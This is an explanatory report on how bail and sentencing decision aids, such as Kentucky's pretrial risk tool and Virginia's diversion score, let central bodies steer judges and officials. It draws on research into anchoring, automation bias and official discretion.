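# Decision aids as instruments of central control over judges and officials

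## What are decision aids, and why does official discretion matter?

Decision aids are programs that inform or advise an official who keeps the formal power to decide. Judges consult them on bail and sentencing, and caseworkers use them for benefits, tax and immigration decisions. An aid that reaches every official in a system gives whoever sets it up a way to steer them all at once.

In an invented case, a judge is about to sentence a man who stole a laptop from an office and has one earlier conviction for theft. The law allows anything from a fine to two years in prison. When she opens the file, her screen shows a suggested sentence of eight months. Below it is a list of twelve earlier thefts, most of which led to sentences of six to ten months. She thinks the man's new job and his repayment of the owner should count for more, so she enters a fine. She then gets a warning that her sentence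 is far below the predicted one and that she must enter reasons before she can close the file.

The suggested eight months is a recommendation, a statement of what the official should do. The list comes from a similar-case system, software that retrieves earlier cases it classes as similar to the present one. The system can retrieve only cases in its case pool, the set of earlier decisions it draws from, so if the pool contained no fines, the judge would see none. The warning is a deviation alert, which appears when a decision differs from the predicted or usual one by more than a set amount.

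The program must predict what a judge would normally do before it can raise that alert, and this may be easier than it sounds. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied misdemeanor bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, and found that small, readable formulas could generally capture the judges' decisions, although in some cases judges differed substantially over similar defendants. But judges usually decide bail in minutes, and such formulas may not capture sentencing decisions after a full trial as well.

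The judge in the example may still impose her fine. But the configuring body (a high court, a ministry, an agency's head office or a software vendor) chose the case pool, the formula behind the eight months and the gap that triggers the warning. If it halves the permitted gap, every judge on the system works under the narrower gap that same day, without a new statute or an appeal ruling.

### Discretion, and who really decides

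Discretion is the room that the law or practical conditions leave an official to choose between outcomes. When the law lets a judge choose a sentence between a fine and two years in prison, it grants discretion. Discretion that comes from practical conditions is less obvious, and it can grow as rules multiply. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) observed that American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic ones. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they had to choose whom to arrest.

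In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. If the judge accepts whatever sentence the screen shows, she keeps all of her formal authority, but most of the real authority passes to the body that configures the decision aid.

Real authority is hard for outsiders to measure. The review *Man and machine* (2026) includes a study in which judges followed 70% of the recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that scores defendants before trial. That figure doesn't show how much the tool influenced them, because a judge who follows a recommendation to release may have meant to release the defendant anyway. To measure the influence, a researcher has to know what the same judges would have decided without the advice.

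Counting overrides, the decisions that depart from a tool's recommendation, has a similar weakness. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel (2026) models a frontline official who applies a default policy over T periods and may override it only K times. The best strategy is to override when the expected improvement exceeds a cut-off that varies with the situation. For example, an official with one override left and a hundred cases to come should save it for something serious. Pokharel also proves that, for a broad class of distributions of possible gains, this ideal official's override rate depends only on the distribution's shape, so doubling the stakes in every case would not make overrides more frequent. Few real officials face an explicit quota, but limited time and a superior's limited patience can work much like one, so a low override rate is poor evidence that officials are content with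 a tool.

### The centre's problem

A ministry or high court might want to steer these decisions because it usually has a policy, often one of treating like cases alike, and depends on thousands of other people to carry it out. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent whose aims may differ from its own and cannot watch everything the agent does.

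Lipsky described the same difficulty from the agent's side. Managers want results that fit the agency's objectives, while frontline workers want to get through their caseload safely and in line with their own preferences. Workers follow mainly the policies that carry a serious sanction, and the centre cannot attach one to every policy.

One of his cases comes from the Boston Housing Authority. In December 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, the authority told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. An applicant who refused all three went to the bottom of the list. The integration plan did not work. Many employees disliked the rule and worried especially about the elderly poor whites whom the authority had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and they "lost"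 some files and found others. Project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office.

In his other example, an official used discretion to reduce punishment. New York State introduced mandatory, severe sentences for drug dealers, which meant that an addict on methadone who occasionally sold a dose faced life imprisonment. The New York district attorney, Richard Kuh, began to charge such people with lesser crimes whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done. In both cases, officials defeated a central policy through choices that the centre could not easily see or prevent. In Boston this protected racial favouritism, and in New York it spared people a sentence that court staff thought far too harsh, so any general argument for or against discretion has to account for both effects.

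A decision aid lets central managers check more decisions with less effort. A manager who checks files by hand can read only a small sample, while software can compare every decision with a predicted one as the official enters it. A system that logged each step would also have made it harder for the Boston clerks to lose a file.

But the central office is also an agent, acting for the public. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that those who develop and deploy decision systems act, to varying degrees, on the public's behalf and can use secrecy to hide choices that serve themselves. On this view, a decision aid might give head office more control over caseworkers without giving the public more control over head office. The chain of agents can be longer still, because a private body may configure the aid. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026),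 in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems on the Canadian government's first federal AI register and found that outside vendors had developed 38.1% of them, compared with 43.3% built in-house.

### From street level to system level

Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, including teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. His central claim was that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, what an applicant receives under a welfare law depends heavily on the official who handles the application.

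Lipsky doubted that anyone could remove this discretion, because much of the work is too complicated to reduce to a set format. Some of it also calls for a response to the individual, and people want a court to notice unusual circumstances. He also argued that discretion persists because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

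Two decades later, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) reported in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that this discretion had largely gone in some agencies. They traced the history of the office that awarded Dutch student grants. Its officials once knew many applicants personally and had enormous leeway. They gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

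The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating each step forced the office to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials still formally assessed applications, but they could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. A 1986 law then spelled out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the grant officers. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy even the form processors disappear, and staff build and maintain the system instead of handling cases.

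Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who must decide what a vague statutory term means before a computer can apply it. In the student grants system, they had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. Because that reading was built into the system, the error could affect more cases than a single grant officer's mistake would have. Dedyaev (2026) adds, in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a rule in software means redesigning the system.

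Bovens and Zouridis limited this claim to large agencies that process routine cases, and they expressly excluded judges. They expected the change to come most easily where the law has an if/then form and one central organisation handles many similar files. A sentencing law that requires a judge to weigh culpability against personal circumstances does not fit this description. In their update, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) again made no claims about courts, though they thought some of the same trends were visible there.

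The claim has held up fairly well for the kind of agency it was meant to describe. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. They also cite findings that fit the claim less well. Inspectors who worked with enforcement software still acted strategically to protect their discretion, and one study of system-level agencies concluded that frontline discretion had become hidden rather than moved. The law had not shifted any power to the programmers either, since a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new software application.

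For courts, then, the idea that discretion moves from judge to designer is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. One reason to take it seriously is that the technology has changed since 2002. The Dutch designers had to translate a statute into explicit rules, which is hopeless when the statute requires little more than weighing the circumstances. A statistical model doesn't need explicit rules because it can be trained on past sentencing decisions.

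### Four settings, from no algorithm to binding rule

The economist Alex Albright offers a useful way to sort these arrangements. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, sets out four settings in order of their reliance on algorithms. Applied to a bail hearing, they look like this:

1. No algorithm. The judge reads the file and decides.
2. Prediction. The judge also sees an estimate of a fact, such as a 20% chance that the defendant will miss his court date.
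3. Prediction and recommendation. The screen shows the 20% and adds "release without money bail".
4. Binding rule. Everyone below a fixed risk score goes free, and the judge has no say.

Turning a prediction into a recommendation involves considerable power, which is easy to overlook. A 20% risk estimate doesn't determine whether a person should go free. Someone has to decide how to weigh missed court dates against nights in jail, and the judge receives that value judgement as part of the recommendation. The body that configures a decision aid can therefore change its recommendations without changing its predictions. Recommendations also affect decisions in practice. In Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions, lenient recommendations raised lenient outcomes by 30–40% in marginal cases.

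In this report, decision aids are tools that give a prediction or recommendation that a person can still reject. Fully automatic decisions, such as the Dutch tax assessments, matter mainly as a comparison and because an aid can end up working like one. The grant officer with the button, for example, legally received a recommendation, but in practice it was close to a binding rule.

Similar-case systems and deviation alerts fit the scheme less neatly. A list of old cases is closer to what Das and colleagues call informational support, tools that retrieve or summarise material and so shape a decision indirectly, because the list predicts nothing by itself. A deviation alert uses a prediction about the judge to put pressure on her. It works like a recommendation that arrives after she has made up her mind.

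### Three kinds of official

How much a decision aid matters depends on what the centre can do to an official who disagrees with it. The centre has the least power over a US federal judge with life tenure. A higher court can reverse her ruling, but Congress cannot cut her pay, and no court administrator can dismiss her for ignoring a decision aid. A judge inside a court hierarchy, as in China and to a lesser degree in many career judiciaries, has superiors who may assess his work and influence his promotion, so a record of his deviation alerts could affect his career for years. An agency officer has the least protection for her view of a case. A superior can give her instructions or require a signature before her decision takes effect, as line chiefs did in the old Dutch grants office. The principal-agent picture suits the officer well because she works for head office, but it suits judges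 badly because their duty is to the law. A ministry that treats judges as its agents assumes that they answer to it, which is the point in dispute.

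## How can advice that officials may reject still change their decisions?

Advice can change an official's decision in two main ways, and whoever configures the decision aid influences both. It can alter what she believes about the case, for instance by convincing her that a defendant is more likely to abscond than she had thought. It can also alter what she stands to lose by deciding one way or the other, which can change her decision even if her view of the defendant stays the same.

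### What a configuring body can set

A real tool makes the settings easier to follow. From 2006 to 2013 Kentucky's courts used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. It was a risk assessment tool, one that scores a person's chance of reoffending, absconding or causing harm. A pretrial officer, who is an administrative employee of the courts, interviewed the defendant in jail, answered twelve yes-or-no questions and added up the points. Albright gives these points for the version in force from 18 March 2011:

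| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| Open warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanor | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
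| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking and could tell the judge the risk level but not the total. The judge set bail in a few minutes.

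A body that configures a tool like this one controls at least nine settings.

1. Target outcome. Someone has to choose what the tool predicts. Kentucky's score covered both missed court dates and new arrests, and a tool that predicted only violent offences would rank the same defendants differently. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives the example of need turning into a predicted cost. An agency that makes this substitution may steer help towards people who have been expensive in the past and away from people who never managed to get any.
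2. Case pool. Kentucky's pretrial agency fitted its score to the state's own records. Such records show how released defendants behaved, but not how detained ones would have behaved, so the predictions are shakiest for the kind of people whom judges habitually jail.
3. Inputs. The body decides which facts count and what proof they need. In Kentucky a local address counted as verified only if at least five people, whom the officer reached through the defendant's phone, could confirm it. A defendant whose friends did not pick up got two extra points. A fact with no place on the form, such as remorse, could not affect the score at all.
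4. Thresholds. A threshold turns a number into a label or a recommended action. Choosing one is a value judgement, as *Man and machine* also holds, and moving it relabels everyone between the old line and the new one.
5. Available options. Officials tend to choose from what the screen offers. If the menu has no entry for a fine, a judge has to remember that fines exist and find another way to record one. US immigration officers released half as many people after their agency removed "release" from its tool's recommendations, although the agency changed the predictions at the same time.
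6. Default. This is what happens if the official does nothing. If the system fills in the recommended sentence and the judge must delete it to enter her own, some recommended sentences will stand because she was in a hurry.
7. Override burden. This is the extra time, explanation, review or career risk that an override brings. In Kentucky it was tiny, because a judge only had to say something like "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. Even small amounts of effort can matter, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work.
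8. Who sees overrides. A log that only the judge can read puts little pressure on her. If the same log goes to a chief judge who decides on promotions, or to a newspaper, she has to think about how each override will look.
9. Updates. The body can change any of the other settings later, and officials may not notice.

Kentucky's own update shows that a technical revision can change a defendant's risk level. On 18 March 2011 the state dropped one of its assessment's 13 questions, changed the points for seven others and raised the threshold for "high risk" from 13 points to 14. Suppose a defendant had a pending case, an earlier misdemeanor conviction, a history of drug abuse, no verified address and no verified means of support. On 17 March he would have had 10 or 11 points, depending on whether someone would vouch for him, and the officer would have called him a moderate risk. A day later,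 in the same circumstances, he would have had 14 points and been a high risk.

### A simple model of one bail decision

The default, the work required to override it, and who sees the overrides all make it easier or harder to disagree with a prediction, without changing the prediction itself. A small model illustrates this effect with invented numbers and does not estimate how any real judge behaves.

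A judge must either release a defendant or detain him. Let p be the chance that he commits misconduct if she releases him. C is the personal cost to her of a visible mistake, such as a released defendant who commits a crime that makes the news. D is the cost she attaches to detaining someone needlessly. She releases him when

p × C < D

With C = 10 and D = 2, she releases anyone whose p is below 2/10, or 0.20.

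McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistakes become visible only when she is lenient, which is a reason to make C so much larger than D. McKay describes a Kentucky judge who in 2018 set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if released, so nobody can show that the judge was wrong.

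Now suppose the tool recommends release, and the judge expects whoever issued the recommendation to take 40% of the blame if the release goes badly. Her C falls from 10 to 6, and her cutoff rises to 2/6, or 0.33. She therefore releases a defendant with a 25% chance of misconduct, whom she would otherwise have detained.

Suppose instead that the tool recommends detention and overriding it adds a burden of 1, perhaps because the judge must write a page of reasons. Her expected loss from releasing the defendant is now p × 10 + 1, which is less than the loss of 2 from detention only when p is below 0.10. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct, whom she would have released without the burden, stays in jail. The prediction and the judge's own estimate of the risk are unchanged in both cases.

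If a is the share of blame that a release recommendation absorbs and B is the burden of releasing someone against the tool's advice, the general cutoff is

(D − B) / ((1 − a) × C)

When B reaches 2, the cutoff falls to zero, and the judge detains everyone for whom the tool recommends detention, even a defendant who poses no risk. A small burden can have this effect if it matches what she thinks is at stake in a needless detention. An overworked official who has stopped caring much about individual cases has a small D, so a few extra clicks could make the advice nearly binding.

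A configuring body can also combine the two effects. If it recommends release, absorbs 40% of the blame and demands written reasons for detention, the judge releases when p × 6 < 2 + 1, and the cutoff rises from 0.20 to 0.50. This changes decisions only for defendants whose risk falls between those two cutoffs, so a court with few such defendants would decide most cases as before.

The model assumes that the judge weighs consequences to herself, which is sometimes false. A judge who considered only what the law required would have no C, so a recommendation could change her decision only by changing her view of the defendant or the law.

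### What happened in Kentucky in 2011

Kentucky's jails and prisons filled up between 2000 and 2010, and the legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. The bill recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk level and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. It did not change the points or the risk levels.

The legislature recommended release without money bail (which Albright calls lenient bail) for scores below 14, the low and moderate scores, which covered about 90% of cases. Judges had been granting it in only 32% of cases, so the recommendation pushed them towards release. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what they were already doing, and a cutoff of 2 would have pushed them to be stricter.

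Kentucky is useful to researchers because judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the law added a recommendation. Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions that district judges made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright excluded those offences because this change could have altered the mix of defendants.

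The first research design, known as differences-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another that the policy did not touch. The new recommendation applied to low- and moderate-risk defendants but not to high-risk defendants. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, an increase of roughly 50%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 points for defendants who scored 0 and 10.1 points for those who scored 13, whose base rate was only 18%. The main weakness is that the scoring formula had changed in March, which left less than three months of data from before the law to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel.

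The second design, which economists call differences-in-discontinuities, compares only defendants close to the line. After the law, a defendant who scored 13 was 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than one who scored 14, although their risk was nearly the same. The recommendation can't account for all of that gap, because the officer also described the defendant who scored 14 as "high risk", and defendants just above the line more often had felony convictions. But both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Since defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail only 16% of the time, this is an increase of about 40%.

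Neither design isolates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and doing so had been optional. If some judges had been ignoring it, part of the change came from their considering the prediction for the first time. The 50% figure is therefore an upper bound on the recommendation's effect.

To estimate how much this mattered, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The "low" label raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and by 9.9 points afterwards. If judges who hear the label always react to it in the same way, the ratio of these effects implies that they used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20% lowers the estimate of 6.2 points by at most 1.6, which leaves an effect of 4.6 to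 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for marginal cases.

A further test uses defendants who faced a misdemeanor charge and had a score of zero, which means no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. They made up 7% of the data. Any judge could tell within seconds that such a person was low risk, so it's hard to see what a judge could have learned from the recommendation. Yet the share of these defendants given lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

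### Blame and its rivals

Judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions if the recommendation had mattered only as information about risk. Albright argues that it reduced their liability, because a judge who followed it can blame the legislature when a released defendant commits a crime. Albright supports this with anecdotes. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney's office set low bail for a man who later killed, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

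The Kentucky data don't record blame, however, and other explanations fit them too. The judges may have taken the law as a statement of public policy that the state had been jailing too many people who could not pay. In the model, this would raise D instead of lowering C. Raising D from 2 to 3.33 moves the cutoff to 0.33, the same as a 40% cut in blame does, so bail decisions alone cannot show whether judges feel protected or have come to agree with the legislature. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's summary of the study, Albright says that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which could describe either effect.

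The effort of overriding a recommendation is another possible explanation, though probably a weak one when an override takes two words. It might matter more than it seems, because the judge has to say those words to a court employee who has just read out the recommendation.

Elected lawmakers made this recommendation, and a software vendor's advice might carry less weight. In a study that Albright cites, Bushway, Owens and Piehl looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that state guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences judges gave, even though the legislature had not intended those numbers and nothing about the crimes justified them. The judges believed the numbers were official, however, so the finding may not extend to a vendor's advice.

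Survey results conflict on whether following a tool actually shields an official from blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) presented 1,098 Chinese citizens with errors by public bodies, and they assigned less blame when an AI system had made or assisted the decision. American respondents were given a story about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if he had decided alone, but the difference disappeared in a later sample. Some seemed to feel that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up his own judgement.

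The American result is some evidence against the liability explanation but doesn't refute it. Judges act on the blame they expect, and they may expect it from a local newspaper or an election opponent, who will be less calm than a survey respondent. Still, if judges learned over the years that following the tool didn't protect them from blame, fear of blame should give the tool less influence over them.

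The public also doesn't seem to mind much how closely officials check the advice. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and had the final say, this gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A court that wants to look fair therefore has little reason to pay for careful review, because people rate a minimal review as nearly as fair.

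### When advice changes what the official believes

Blame and effort can change the decision of an official who has already made up her mind about the facts. Advice can also change her estimate of p, sometimes for no good reason.

Anchoring is the effect that a number has on later estimates, even when the number is irrelevant. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced a hypothetical repeat shoplifter after hearing a prosecutor's demand. The researchers had told the judges beforehand that the demand was random. The article concludes that judges are probably susceptible to anchoring, but it calls the research preliminary, and sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter is very different from sentencing at a real hearing. If a random number can influence a sentence, a suggested sentence from an official system should have at least as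 much influence, because it appears relevant.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The second error matters for deviation alerts, because an official may come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that her decision is sound.

A recent experiment suggests that advice has a modest effect on experts' decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The experiment classed each estimate as above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts switched sides 67 times. Good advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases, and bad advice overturned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments with advice. Time pressure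 did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are about to become public officials of a kind. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The experiment could detect both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement. The cadets were less prone to these biases than members of the public of similar age and education, and their trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated. Their training in AI and career interest in getting such decisions right may explain the difference, although the comparison can't prove it. The experiment was also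 only a twelve-minute survey, which the cadets took for a small amount of course credit.

Some experiments find no automation bias. In one pair of studies, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. People may defer to advice whatever its source. This distinction hardly matters to the body that configures a decision aid, because it cares whether officials follow the recommendation, even if they would have followed a colleague's just as readily.

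Small effects matter more than they appear to for two further reasons. First, when many officials err independently, some are too harsh and others too lenient, so their errors partly cancel out, but when they all lean towards the same recommendation, their errors point the same way, and whoever sets the recommendation chooses the direction. Second, Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A tool that officials trust after several thousand sensible recommendations would therefore be a good way to get them to accept a few bad ones.

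These effects depend on circumstances. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far users are accountable for the result. The body that configures a decision aid controls the interface and much of the accountability.

### Advice that officials follow for some people and not for others

Officials may also show selective adherence, following advice when it agrees with what they already think of a group and discounting it when it doesn't. The second teacher study tested this by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human again made no significant difference.

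Something similar may happen in real courts. *Man and machine* reports that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges in Virginia would depart from the advice of a risk assessment tool for sentencing. Departures associated with the first three tended to be lenient, but Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. This pattern is consistent with bias, but it could also reflect facts in the case file that the researchers did not have.

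Officials' selective adherence to advice limits what a ministry or high court can achieve by issuing it. A ministry might introduce lenient advice to treat like cases alike, and find that officials accept it for people they sympathise with and override it for everyone else. The average sentence would fall as planned but the gap between groups would grow, and a ministry that monitored only the average would count this as a success.

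### A trial that found almost nothing

The first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool with real judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in some bail hearings but not in others, and chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, with hints that it made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. The 70% compliance rate mentioned earlier comes from a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). *Man and machine* notes that, in the sample of 1,891 cases, the tool made no significant difference to how often judges wrongly released or wrongly restrained people.

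*Man and machine* concludes from this and other work that decision aids have had at most modest effects on judges, and that fears of over-reliance lack support. The other work is weaker. It includes a meta-analysis that found somewhat fewer incarcerations where courts used risk assessment tools, but more than half of its 22 observational studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, the tool's influence on judges faded over time.

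The findings from Kentucky and Dane County may be compatible. The later analysis of the Dane County trial counted errors, and a tool can change a fair number of decisions without changing the error rate. The model also suggests that advice will have the most effect when it differs greatly from existing practice and reduces the downside of following it. Kentucky's legislature set its cutoff at 14 when existing practice corresponded to about 4, and it gave judges a statute to cite. In Dane County, the early analysis suggested that the tool's recommendations were, if anything, unnecessarily severe, unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. A judge who already released most of the people in the disputed range had no strong reason to start detaining them because of a score.

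The trial also varied only whether the judge saw the tool. It did not test the effect of changing thresholds, requiring written reasons, or sending overrides to a superior. Its null result therefore applies to a tool that a judge could ignore with little consequence.

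## Who gains power when software recommends a sentence?

Like sentencing software, the US federal sentencing guidelines turn facts about a case into a suggested sentence. Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission in 1984 because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The law had support from liberals, who objected to the unequal treatment, and from conservatives, who thought sentences were too lenient. Under the commission's guidelines, which took effect in 1987, a table largely determined the sentence.

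The federal sentencing table has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. The judge starts from a base level for the crime, adds levels for facts such as the size of a theft or the use of a gun, subtracts some if the defendant accepts responsibility, and reads off a range in months. At level 20, a defendant with little or no record faces 33 to 41 months. If the commission decides that a common fact adds two more levels, the same defendant faces 41 to 51 months in every federal court in the country. American guideline systems typically turn a few variables into a range like this, and *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* describes the federal system as the most restrictive of them.

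Until 2005, judges had to stay inside the guideline range unless an exception applied. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because a judge could raise the maximum sentence by finding facts that no jury had considered. To fix this, the court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still work out the range and take it into account, but they may sentence outside it.

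A literature review by the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes an article which found that the change had "little to no impact on the average length of federal sentences" and attributed this mainly to anchoring. That may be right, but a judge who has used the table for fifteen years may also have come to think its ranges are fair. An average can also stay flat while some judges become harsher and others more lenient.

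As with bail, a close match between recommended and actual sentences is weak evidence that the recommendations influenced judges. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) avoided this problem by using the arithmetic mistakes mentioned earlier, which changed sentences even though they had nothing to do with the crimes. In their Maryland data, about one guidelines worksheet in ten contained an error. The method would fail if staff made "mistakes" on purpose for defendants they thought deserved harsher sentences.

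### Virginia's lowest-risk quarter

Virginia shows how a central body can use such a number to pursue a policy. In 1994 its legislature abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Diversion usually meant probation, though for someone facing more than a year in prison it could mean a shorter jail term. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission had to work out which offenders were suitable for diversion.

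Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe how the commission built its tool. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the ordinary guidelines recommended jail or prison. The commission took a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, looked for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years, and turned them into points. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more prior incarcerations added only 9. The commission then set the cutoff so that the lowest-scoring quarter fell below it. From July 2002, judges received a cover sheet for each person in this group with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked.

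The cutoff therefore came from a target for prison space. Nobody had shown that this quarter was safe to release or that the next few per cent were not. The judge could not tell from the sheets either, because the score ranked defendants without giving their probability of reoffending.

The choice of what to predict mattered as well. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls the choice of an outcome variable a normative exercise, and Virginia is an example. Young people reoffend more, so a tool that predicts reconviction counts youth against a defendant, although judges have traditionally counted it in his favour because they consider the young less culpable. Anyone could at least look up how the points worked, because Virginia publishes the tool and does not rely on proprietary software, as *Assessing Risk* notes.

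### What the judges did with the tick

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Those just above it, who had no tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The tick affected sentencing, but judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases in which they received one.

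The second comparison tested whether the policy had worked, using the two years before and the two years after adoption. Defendants who were not eligible for the tool were used to account for other changes over time. The policy had almost no net effect on the incarceration rate or the length of sentences. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The commission had never recommended harsher sentences for these defendants, but judges had apparently read an empty box as a bad sign. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point.

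The results of a separate tool for sex offenders were even further from what the commission wanted. The tool could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores. After its adoption, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, and several judges suggested this to them in interviews. In the bail model from the previous section, this would lower C, the personal harm to a judge from a visible mistake. Sex offences made up only about 3% of the cases, so these estimates are less certain than the one for nonviolent offenders.

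Judges also resisted the tool's harsher treatment of young defendants. With full compliance, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by only 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. The judges' resistance is hard to call simply good or bad, because it defeated the legislature's aim of imprisoning fewer people and also protected defendants whom the scoring system treated harshly.

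One reason for the weak compliance is that judges could ignore the tick recommending diversion without explaining why. Virginia required written reasons only for a sentence outside the guidelines, and the tick added diversion to the sentences that complied without removing jail within the original range. Most of the Virginia judges whom Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018) surveyed for *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* opposed a rule that would make them explain such refusals. A strong majority also said that the alternatives to prison in their area were inadequate at best, so some may have wanted to follow the recommendation but had nowhere suitable to send the defendant.

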